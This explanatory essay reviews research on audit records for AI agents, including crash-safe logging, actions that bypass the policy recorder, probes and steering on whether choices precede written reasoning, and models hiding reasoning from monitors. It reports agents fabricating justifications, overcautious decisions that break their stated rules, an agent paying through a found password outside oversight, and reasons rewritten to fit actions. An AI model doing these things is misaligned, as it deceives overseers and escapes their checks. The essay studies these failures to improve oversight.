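The weakened setting exists because waiting for a disk takes time. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that a system that answers before it has stored anything durably cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash. Beshane's prototype can run with or without waiting for the disk, and its signed receipts show which setting applied. Waiting for each record to be stored cut its throughput from about 27,193 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16.

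In Shaw's product, the disk accounts for less of the delay. Each customer organisation has its own chain, and entries can be added only one at a time. Each entry occupies the chain for about 13 milliseconds, of which the disk takes about 2.5. Messages between the policy decision point and the database take up much of the rest. Over five repetitions, one customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 rulings a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) while answering 99% of requests within half a second.

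A single shop's refund agent is unlikely to need 58 rulings a second. A company with hundreds of busy agents might, although it could split them among several chains. Four customers together received about 3.1 times as many rulings as one. Distance to the database could be a bigger problem. When Shaw added a 50-millisecond delay in each direction, clients received only about one ruling a second.

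### Refuse the action or let it run

When the log is down, a fail-closed system blocks the action and a fail-open system lets it go ahead. People who build these systems disagree about which is right, partly because they want the log for different purposes.

Shaw recommends fail-closed for any agent whose rules the system is supposed to enforce. It is the only setting under which an auditor can expect every refund to have a prior ruling. But while Shaw's database was down after a kill, more than nine in ten requests got no ruling. A shop with this setting would have stopped paying refunds until the database came back, even though the agent and the payment system were working.

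*NovaFabric* takes the opposite position. Arslan quotes its rule that capture "must never stall or fail the agent". If the event collector is unreachable, the system drops some events under a stated policy. That makes sense for a tool that only monitors agents, because customers wouldn't accept one that could halt their business. But the missing entries are likely to come from moments when something was going wrong, which an investigator cares about most. Losses can also go unnoticed. Shaw cites a gateway for language-model traffic whose first audit queue silently lost data in production.

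As a compromise, Shaw's fail-open setting lets a call run if no ruling arrives, but only after the client library has written a marker to a local file and waited for it to reach the disk. The marker is a pre-action record, though it contains no ruling. In the tests with the client library, 103 calls ran with only a marker. Another 65 had both a marker and a ruling, because the ruling arrived after the library had stopped waiting. Counting markers and rulings separately would count those 65 calls twice. Shaw didn't test what happens to the markers if the client crashes.

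An attacker who can overload the log could also stop a fail-closed shop from paying refunds, or get a fail-open shop to pay them without checking its rules. A sensible answer is to choose the setting for each type of action, which a system called Tracekit allows, according to Shaw. The shop could block refunds while the log is down but still let the agent look up orders, since a missing record of a lookup does little harm.

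The default also matters, because many customers will never change it. Shaw's product fails open by default, even for agents whose rules it otherwise enforces, so a company that kept the default settings wouldn't get the guarantee that Shaw measured.

### Actions that never reach the recorder

The counts so far cover only calls that were submitted for a ruling. Suppose the refund agent can also run commands on the shop's server and finds the password for the payment provider there. It could then pay a customer directly. The policy decision point would receive no request and issue no ruling, so the log would have no gap in its numbering and would pass all of Shaw's checks.

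Shaw's crash tests assume that every call reaches the policy decision point. B states the same limit for signed rulings, which cover only the systems that request them. But Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, found that some calls arriving by one of the same product's four routes never reached that point and left no record of a ruling.

To find actions that bypassed the log, the shop needs a record kept by someone else. Its payment provider records every refund, so an auditor can look for refunds that have no matching ruling. This check is harder for an e-mail or a deleted file, because there may be no outside record of it.

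The shop can also prevent the agent from paying without leaving a record by keeping the payment password from it. The agent then has to request each payment, and the request creates the record. Arslan describes a related design, Proof of Execution, that depends on giving credentials only to the component that carries out the action.

### Reasons rewritten to fit the action

Even when a record is made before the action, the reason and the choice can get out of order while the software is putting the record together.

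*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. In this experiment, groups of agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Each agent wrote an answer followed by a one-sentence reason, but the experimenters drew its action at random instead of taking it directly from the answer. The draw used their estimates of how likely the model was to choose each option. If the estimate for dismissal was 40%, the agent would dismiss the alert four times in ten, even when it had written in favor of escalation.

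Where agents could see one another's reasons, the action drawn differed from the one the agent had argued for in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. Magistrali and Shani discarded the original reasons in these cases. In 11.0% of all decisions, they had the model write a new reason to fit the action, and in 16.2% they left the reason blank. They describe the new reasons as post hoc justifications.

The mismatches came from this way of drawing actions, and the model, Llama-3.1-8B, was small, so the figures don't show how often a working agent contradicts itself. But a company could easily build something similar by accident, for instance if its software rejected any record whose reason didn't match the tool call and asked the agent to try again. Every reason in the resulting log would fit its action and carry a timestamp from before the payment. An auditor would also need the rejected drafts to find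 the reasons that the agent had written to fit the action.

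## Is the choice made before the reason is written?

Even if the shop's software keeps the first reason the agent writes and never asks for another draft, the model may have chosen the refund before writing that reason. Researchers can't determine this from the text, so they look for signs of the choice in the model's internal activity before, during and after the written reasoning. They can predict the choice before the reasoning starts on some tasks, but only when the reasoning is almost finished on others.

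### Reading and changing a choice from the inside

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers (2,560 of them in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model). A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers. To build one for refunds, researchers could record the numbers just before the reasoning starts in 500 past cases, note which cases ended in a refund, and fit a weight to each number:

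ŷ = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of numbers and w the list of weights. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the sum into a score ŷ between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on cases it wasn't fitted to.

Probe studies usually report AUROC, or AUC for short. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ended in a refund than to a randomly chosen case that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

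A good score shows only that the internal activity and the choice go together. To find out whether the activity affects the choice, researchers use steering, which means changing the numbers while the model runs. They average the activity over the refund cases (μ₊) and over the others (μ₋), and take the difference as a direction:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activity in a new case, and α sets how much of the direction v is added to it. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the refund average is (5, 2) while the other average is (1, 4). Then v is the difference, (4, −2). If h is (2, 3) and α is 0.5, the result is (4, 2), which is much closer to the refund average. If the agent now pays when it otherwise wouldn't have, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction has no such effect, then v plays some part in the choice.

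### Tool calls that a probe can predict

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the choice of whether to call a tool. The study tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. The available tools could handle some of the requests but not others. Before the models had written any reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

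The probes did worse early in the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end. The early and final readings agreed more than 80% of the time. However, a tool call was the right action in about 57% of cases in one of the sets, so a probe that always predicted a call would often be right too, which makes the agreement less impressive.

The researchers then pushed the models toward or away from a tool call, in 100 new cases for each direction. At the strongest setting, the push changed these shares of the choices:

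| Model and set of requests | Call became no call | No call became call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices.

In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally reasoned that it couldn't play music and told the user so. When pushed toward a tool call, it again noted that the request was about music, not volume, but then suggested that the user might want the song played with the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

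Steering the model in the other direction produced a more plausible excuse. A user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe predicted a tool call with 99.92% probability. Under steering, the model wrote almost three times as much as before, questioned whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and asked the user for more details. Someone reading the log might well think the agent was being careful.

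Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how the reasoning changed. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the changed cases. In 53 of them, the reasoning included made-up facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. Steering away from a call produced hesitation more often than fabrication.

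Unlike readers of ordinary logs, the researchers in these experiments know what changed the choice, because they steered the models themselves. The written reasons don't mention the steering. But the steering continued while the models were writing, so the experiments don't show that the models' state before the first word had already determined the choice. The text may also have been part of how the steering worked. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its reasoning switched on than off (62% against 29% for added calls on When2Call), perhaps because each sentence in favour of a call made the next one more likely.

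### Answers that take shape during the reasoning

How early a probe can predict the answer seems to depend on how much the model needs to reason. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took their reading at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning begins. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, show the pattern:

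| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Recognising that a soldier at Iwo Jima couldn't have spoken into an iPhone takes no working out, unlike finding the order of three books on a shelf from clues about which stands to the right of which. Across the five models, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction but never fell below 0.98 for anachronisms and acceptable behaviour. A low AUC doesn't always mean that the model reached its answer by reasoning, though. Gemma 2 2B had an AUC of 0.69 on logical deduction, and reasoning didn't improve its answers.

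Steering changed answers in this study too, and more often than a random push of the same size. The comparison matters because any large enough push can reduce a model to guessing, which changes about half the answers to a yes-or-no question. Some explanations relied on an invented fact. One model, pushed toward calling a sentence plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected a statement that said the same thing.

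A judge model sorted a random sample of 200 answers that steering had made wrong. In 47, a false premise supported the answer. In 40, the premises were true but didn't support the answer, and 108 had both faults. More than half of the sample was therefore confused reasoning rather than a coherent argument for a fixed conclusion. Cox and colleagues also steered the models while the models were writing the answer itself, so some of the steering may have directly affected the choice of answer word.

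In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a choice closer to an agent's work, in which an assistant following a group conversation decides whether to speak up, for example to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning, and compared the probe with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.631, and the probe did hardly any better before the reasoning started, at 0.664. The probe was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 at the end.

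In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the choice was readable straight after the prompt, at 0.997. This version also made better decisions, scoring 0.620 against 0.536 on a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight. A company that chose its agent on performance alone might therefore pick the one that decides at once, and any reason field it then added would be filled in after the choice was made.

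In the reasoning version, another probe could partly identify what kind of help the conversation called for before the decision appeared. Choosing among five kinds, such as a factual correction or a definition, it was right about half the time before the reasoning and a third of the time at the end of it, compared with 20% for guessing. The model may have recognised the situation first and worked out what to do later. For the refund agent, that would mean registering a damaged product and an angry customer before deciding to pay.

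### Why the tool-call result may look stronger than it is

*Why2Speak* and the tool-call study used models from the same family, so the difference between them probably has more to do with the tasks and the checks. The request and the list of tools often make it obvious whether any tool fits. A probe that detects a good fit will predict the call, even if the model hasn't yet used that information to choose. Mendi and Bent compared their probe with a classifier that sees only the text, which helps to show whether the probe detects a choice or just a good fit. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe no such comparison.

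Mendi and Bent also found that mixing different kinds of conversation made the choice look readable earlier than it was. The moments that called for speaking and many of those that called for silence came from different sources, so a probe could score well by telling the sources apart. They got their lower figures by comparing similar conversations. One of the two tool-call sets has the same weakness, because it takes its solvable requests from one collection and its unsolvable ones from another. The steering results don't depend on this difference in sources, but the early AUROC on that set might.

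The measurements along the reasoning in *Why2Speak* are limited to four positions in 196 cases, and they used short reconstructed contexts. On full conversations, the probe did find a modest early signal.

### The next word or the final answer

A probe can also pick up an upcoming word that has little to do with the model's decision. Suppose the refund agent writes, "A replacement would take two weeks, so a refund is better." Just before "replacement", the model's internal activity has to contain whatever it needs to produce that word. A probe reading that activity might indicate that the agent has chosen a replacement.

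Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which a model follows a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. They looked at the moment just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to identify the candidate about to appear and another to identify the final answer, both from the same internal activity.

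For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with the probes right 86.7% and 24.0% of the time. When the researchers added an artificial signal for the final answer, the second probe did clearly better even at a tenth of the signal's full strength, so it was able to detect that kind of signal. The model might still have stored its answer in a form that the probe couldn't read.

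The timing also supports this. The probe identified Qwen3.5-4B's answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, 39.3% of the time four tokens before, and 85.7% of the time one token before. The last figure alone doesn't show that the model had already chosen its answer, because the probe may only have detected that it was about to write the word.

In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity just before one candidate's name with activity from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The model can evidently name one option and choose another, though the test wasn't designed to show that the final answer is immune to such changes.

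The paper also reports a result that goes against its main finding. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and a different kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next option. The final-answer probe beat guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the next-option probe. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40.2 points ahead. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

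Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the result, because the model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed together. They tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes failed to train. The result may have reversed because a model has to work out the puzzles step by step but can recall the answers to many of the knowledge questions. That would fit Cox and colleagues' results, but nobody has tested it here.

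In the studies above, this criticism applies more to readings taken at the end of the reasoning than to earlier ones. Esakkiraja, Cox and their colleagues took their early readings before the reasoning began, when the next word was the start of the reasoning, not the answer. In *Why2Speak*, the decision comes directly after the reasoning, so the jump to 0.976 may partly reflect a word the model was about to write or, as Mendi and Bent warn, text it had already written. Their finding that the choice was barely readable three quarters of the way through doesn't have this problem, although a low score could also mean the probe missed something.

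### A leaning is not yet a choice

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases against one another, so a value close to 1 is weak evidence of how firmly a model has decided. If every case that ended in a refund scored 0.55 and every other case scored 0.45, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though the probe gave close to even odds in each case.

A model's early leaning can also change. In the tool-call study, the early and final readings differed in up to a fifth of cases. Cox and colleagues describe early answers as held "defeasibly", because swapping in misleading reasoning often overturned them. A model can thus favour a refund at first and still decide against it after writing a reason to refuse. To call the choice settled, a researcher would have to show that the model's later writing could no longer change it.

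A written reason can be true even if the model made its choice before writing it. If the model chose a refund because the tank was cracked, a sentence citing the crack is accurate even though it came afterwards. A late choice doesn't guarantee honesty, because the reasoning can still leave out an influence, as it did in the planted-hint studies. Probes can therefore help establish when a choice formed, but not what caused it.

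### From small open models to frontier ones

Researchers need access to a model's internal activity to run these tests, so they mostly use open models. The main results above come from models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and don't carry over easily to the far larger models behind many commercial agents. It isn't clear whether they would overstate or understate how often those models choose before writing a reason. A more capable model can settle more questions without writing anything, but it may also have had more training in using written reasoning to reach its answers.

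The evidence is mixed. Cox and colleagues found that, on logical deduction, early probes had the highest AUC in the largest model of each family. But on GPT-OSS-20B, which its developer had trained to reason before answering, early probes did considerably worse than on the smaller models in three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suspect that such a model does more of the deciding in its written reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues, by contrast, did well at predicting the same model's tool calls before it started to reason, although the early readings agreed less often with the final ones than in their two main models.

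The failed steering is weak evidence because GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues thought this design needed a different technique, so they left the model out of their own steering tests.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A simpler test provides evidence on frontier models by measuring what they can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems under this condition that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

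UK AISI, a government body that tests models before their release, presents this as part of a wider trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

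OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers an explanation. Models that learn to predict text better during pretraining can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Further training, by reinforcement learning or on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with pretraining and calls for all the leading developers to publish their figures.

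A model that can solve a problem silently may not do so when it has room to write. The institute also relied on explicit instructions when it tested whether models can leave specified content out of their reasoning, and 凤凰网 notes that the institute gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving the content out, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

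Still, the trend weakens METR's argument from task difficulty. Even in a complicated fraud investigation, a later model might reach its verdict before writing its first sentence and then write a thorough report.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest training against this by penalising a model whenever a probe can predict its action with high confidence before the reasoning starts. They haven't tried it. The penalty might make the model rely more on its written reasoning, or it might only move the early leaning to a part of its internal activity that the probe doesn't read.

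## Does the action follow the written reason?

A model that leans towards a refund before it writes anything can still choose something else if its own text affects what it does next. For the action to follow the written reason, the decision has to follow from the reason and the tool call has to match the decision. A refund agent could fail at the first step by writing that the tank is cracked and the rules allow a full refund, then deciding to offer a replacement. It could fail at the second by deciding on a replacement but sending the call for a refund. Sato's comparison of the declared action with the executed one would catch the mismatched call. Catching a decision that doesn't follow from its reason is harder, because someone has to work out what the reason implies.

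### From stated decision to action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured both steps in simulated Texas Hold'em poker. Four agents running on the same model played 200 hands together, with their chips reset before each hand. Some had to write their reasoning, then a line beginning "DECISION:" with one of four words (fold, check, call or raise), and then the action in a format the simulator could execute.

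When Wang read the decision from that tagged line, it contradicted the action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang also used a simple program to guess the decision from the agents' prose by taking the last phrase like "should raise". The guessed decision contradicted the action in 26.4% of the replies the program could read for Haiku, and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of these contradictions were reading errors, because an agent thinking aloud mentions several moves before settling on one, and the program often picked the wrong one.

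A company that wants to compare decisions with actions should therefore make the agent state its decision in a fixed field. Some entries may still be missing. DeepSeek-Reasoner produced a readable tag in only 62% of its replies, because it sometimes stopped before reaching that line. The low contradiction rates are also less impressive than they seem, because the model writes the tag and the action moments apart in the same reply and only has to repeat itself.

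### From reason to decision

To test the other step, Wang had agents write down their inputs and the rule they were applying. One input was equity, roughly the chance of winning the hand. The other was pot odds, the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

Calling 10 chips into a pot of 50, for example, gives 10 / 60 = 0.167. In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167. It then restated the rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The rule gives a clear answer:

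1. Is 0.42 below 0.167? No, so the agent shouldn't fold.
2. Is 0.42 above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217? Yes, so it should raise.

The agent wrote down its decision to call, then explained that raising wasn't justified because of "the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents". It then called, so a check that compared only the decision with the action would have found nothing wrong.

Haiku's actions often didn't follow from its written reasons. In 150 hands, Wang could analyse 653 decisions that differed from the reference move. In 37.8% of them the agent had misjudged its equity, and 28.8% were borderline. In the remaining 33.4%, or 218 decisions, the inputs were reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. All but one of the 218 (99.5%) were too cautious, typically a call or a fold where the rule required a raise. Wang takes this as a sign of hedging,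 since errors in comparing two numbers should go both ways. The 99.5% also partly reflects how often the rule required a raise, because any departure from a raise is more cautious.

When Wang told agents to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand, the share of decisions that broke the stated rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, which supports the hedging explanation. Most of the remaining errors were still cautious. Other models may fail differently. Broken rules accounted for only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, and misjudged equity for about half.

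The prompt supplied the rule word for word, so an agent that copied it out may not have adopted it. The rule is also crude, and calling may sometimes have been the better play. But an auditor still faces the same problem, because a log can contain accurate inputs and the correct rule next to a decision that came from something else. A refund agent might note that the order is nine days old and that the shop allows refunds within 30 days, then refuse the refund because the case seems doubtful. The shop's software can catch that mismatch by recomputing the rule if the agent records the inputs and the rule in separate fields, but it can't catch an influence that the agent never wrote down.

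### Giving the agent someone else's reasoning

Comparing a reason with a decision shows whether the two are consistent, but not whether the reason affected the decision. To find that out, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the agent acts differently.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this in *Computation, Not Memory* with an agent that tidies a small file system. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. At the start it sees which files are locked. After every second command, a background program flips the lock on one file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. To know that, the agent has to keep track of the flips.

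Written reasoning greatly reduced rule-breaking. Without it, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. In a set of saved situations, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut the rate from 49% to 6%, while a row of dots of the same length left it at 47%. An accurate table of every lock lowered it only to 32%.

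For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that were identical except that one file was locked in one version and unlocked in the other. They had each model reason about both versions, then exchanged the two texts. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When given its reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was actually unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file after the swap in 41 of 104 pairs, although swaps had little effect on it when the lock had changed since the start.

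Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which had to fetch a key and open a door on a small grid. They took part of the reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another where the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave the move from the inserted reasoning a probability of 60 to 67% and its original move 13 to 17%.

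Okcu and colleagues inserted one sentence claiming that the model's second-favourite move was correct. This always changed the model's preference when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Later text may therefore still change a leaning that a probe can detect early.

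These swaps are the best evidence for Pan's claim that a reason written first can help cause the action. They don't rule out rationalization, because the researchers chose which text the model saw. When the refund agent writes its own reason, the threat of a bad review could still lead it to write about the cracked tank, and that sentence could then help cause the payment.

It is also unclear which part of the text affects the action. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the conclusion and the plan more than the supporting facts. In a refund record, changing "cracked" to "intact" might make no difference if the next sentence were still "so I will refund 450 dollars".

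The evidence comes from simple tasks and models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Researchers can edit an open model's reasoning, but companies that sell access to the largest models generally don't allow this, so it isn't known whether those models follow swapped reasoning as closely.

### Reasons that go stale

A reason that was correct when the agent wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent acts. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background program then announced that the file was now locked. When the agent acted without reasoning again, its old note made it more likely to break the rule by moving the locked file. It did so in 31 of the 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its earlier notes from the prompt.

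Fresh reasoning helped, but the agent still moved the file in 21 cases. In all of them the same file's lock had flipped earlier, so the agent may have confused the new announcement with an old one. When the researchers labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such errors fell from 26 to 13 in a rerun. In episodes twice as long, keeping all the old reasoning in the prompt lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the agent also reasoned before each action.

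Even a record that is true when written can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the refund agent writes at 14:00 that the tank is cracked and nobody has refunded the order. At 14:01 a colleague refunds the customer by phone, and at 14:02 the agent pays again. It would be safer for the agent to check the current state of the order and write its reason immediately before each action, rather than as early as possible. The software could also reject the record if any fact in it changes before the payment goes out.

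Another problem with a single record at the start of a long task is that agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B write a plan and then carry out the task with that plan in the prompt. A run counted as following the plan if every step that could be checked happened in the stated order, even with other actions in between. The models followed their plans in 12 to 45% of runs on simulated household chores, software repair and one of two sets of web tasks, and in 42 to 68% of runs on the other set of web tasks.

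On the household chores, the models followed longer plans less often. They kept to 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but to only 5 to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the automatic checker agreed only weakly with human judges, who agreed with each other about as weakly. Dropping a step can also be sensible when something unexpected happens. But an auditor who had only the opening plan would often be wrong about what the agent did.

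### Answers that survive a false premise

One experiment seems to contradict the results of the swaps. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-4o answer questions with written reasoning, reversed the first step of that reasoning, and let the agent continue from there. Another model judged that the new answer meant the same as the old one in 92% of cases on general knowledge and 96% on science, but only 20% on mathematics. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, yet the agent's answer barely changed.

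Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "reasoning theater", meaning that it doesn't affect the answer. The experiment differs from the file-lock swap in ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Khanzadeh | Mouseli and Moayedi |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers changed | The first step of the reasoning | All of the reasoning |
| What the model wrote afterwards | The remaining steps and the answer | Only the command |
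| Where else it could get the answer | Often from its training | Only by working through the history |

Because GPT-4o wrote the remaining steps itself, it could correct the false premise, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. The corrected reasoning may then have led to its answer. The file-lock agent had no chance to correct anything before it acted, and it couldn't have learned during training whether beta.log was locked. Mathematics is closer to the file-lock task because the model has to work out the answer, and in mathematics the altered step usually did change the answer.

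The percentages are doubtful. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but discusses results from 30 pieces of reasoning, and it would take at least 40 to produce all three percentages.

The contrast fits METR's distinction between easy and hard tasks. A false first sentence is probably less likely to change a routine refund than a refund that depends on which of four partial refunds the customer has already received.

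### Better reasons without better choices

If written reasons controlled choices closely, improving the reasons should usually improve the choices. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. If it is worth 30 dollars to you and the highest rival bid is 20, you pay 20 whether you bid 25 or 30, but if you bid 19, you miss the chance to buy it for 20.

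Each agent wrote a short plan before it bid. When the prompt laid out the possible outcomes, bidding errors fell by roughly half, but the plans did not show a matching increase in signs of understanding the strategy. A prompt to consider the worst case changed the plans without clearly improving the bids. A plan of about 70 words may leave out much of what influences a model's bid. The four models, including GPT-4o, are also old. More capable models already bid close to the best strategy, which leaves little room for a prompt to help.

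Checking an agent's reasons before it commits to them may not change its choices much either. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unsupported steps in an agent's reasoning and has the agent repair them before it answers. On one set of questions that require several facts, the repairs raised the share of reasoning with no detected faults from 34% to 81%, but the share of exactly correct answers barely moved, from 44.0% to 43.7%. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, and the same kind of audit both guided the repairs and scored the repaired reasoning. Still, a company that made its agent revise each reason until it passed a check could end up with a log of much better-looking reasons for decisions of the same quality.

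### How asking for a reason changes the choice

Requiring an agent to record its reasons may change what it decides. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer survey questions as imaginary American residents, such as whether they would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile from home. Each model answered the same questions in three formats: choice only, choice followed by a brief reason, and reason followed by choice. The table shows how often a model's answer differed from its choice-only answer, out of 360 comparisons per figure.

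| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Some of these differences are due to chance, because the models generated each answer with some randomness. But chance can't easily explain why writing the reason first changed so many more of Qwen's and Gemma's answers. Both models also became less supportive of the housing on average. Qwen mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often when it wrote its reason first than when it explained a choice it had already made. Writing the reason first may have made it focus more on how close the building would be.

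The designer of a record therefore has to choose whether the agent writes its decision or its reason first. Recording the decision first may disturb the agent's decisions less, but the reason can't have influenced the decision. If the reason comes first, it can influence the decision, and the agent may then decide differently from one that keeps no such record. That change could be for the better, as in the file-lock task, where reasoning before acting prevented most of the violations.

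Asking for an explanation may affect reasoning models' choices less. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 dollars, worth 4,000 on average, or 3,500 dollars for certain. The models had to give their choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical one. Asking for one sentence moved most of the conversational models closer to the option with the higher average payoff, and asking for mathematics often moved them away again. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, hardly changed, but some other reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did change.

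The prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so many models probably gave the choice first. Ge and colleagues didn't test the order separately. Even when the choice comes first, the request for an explanation can influence it, because the model reads the request before choosing.

A shop that tests its refund agent without a reason field and then adds one at launch is therefore deploying an agent whose decisions it hasn't tested. Adding the field after a disputed refund and rerunning the case may not show why the agent paid, either. The agent might now refuse the refund, and even if it pays again, the reason it gives will be for the new run.

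## Does committing in advance discipline people? The evidence from preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by filing a time-stamped plan of its hypotheses, design and analysis before collecting or looking at the data. Psychologists took this up in the 2010s, after other teams failed to reproduce the results of many well-known experiments. OSF, a large registry, held 38 plans in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019, as Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues report in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020). Other researchers have since checked whether filing a plan changes what scientists publish.

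### The habits it was meant to stop

Suppose a psychologist tests whether a memory exercise helps students. It doesn't help overall, but the left-handed students happen to improve, so she presents this in her paper as her prediction. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It is a clear case of post-hoc rationalization, because she came up with the hypothesis after seeing the result.

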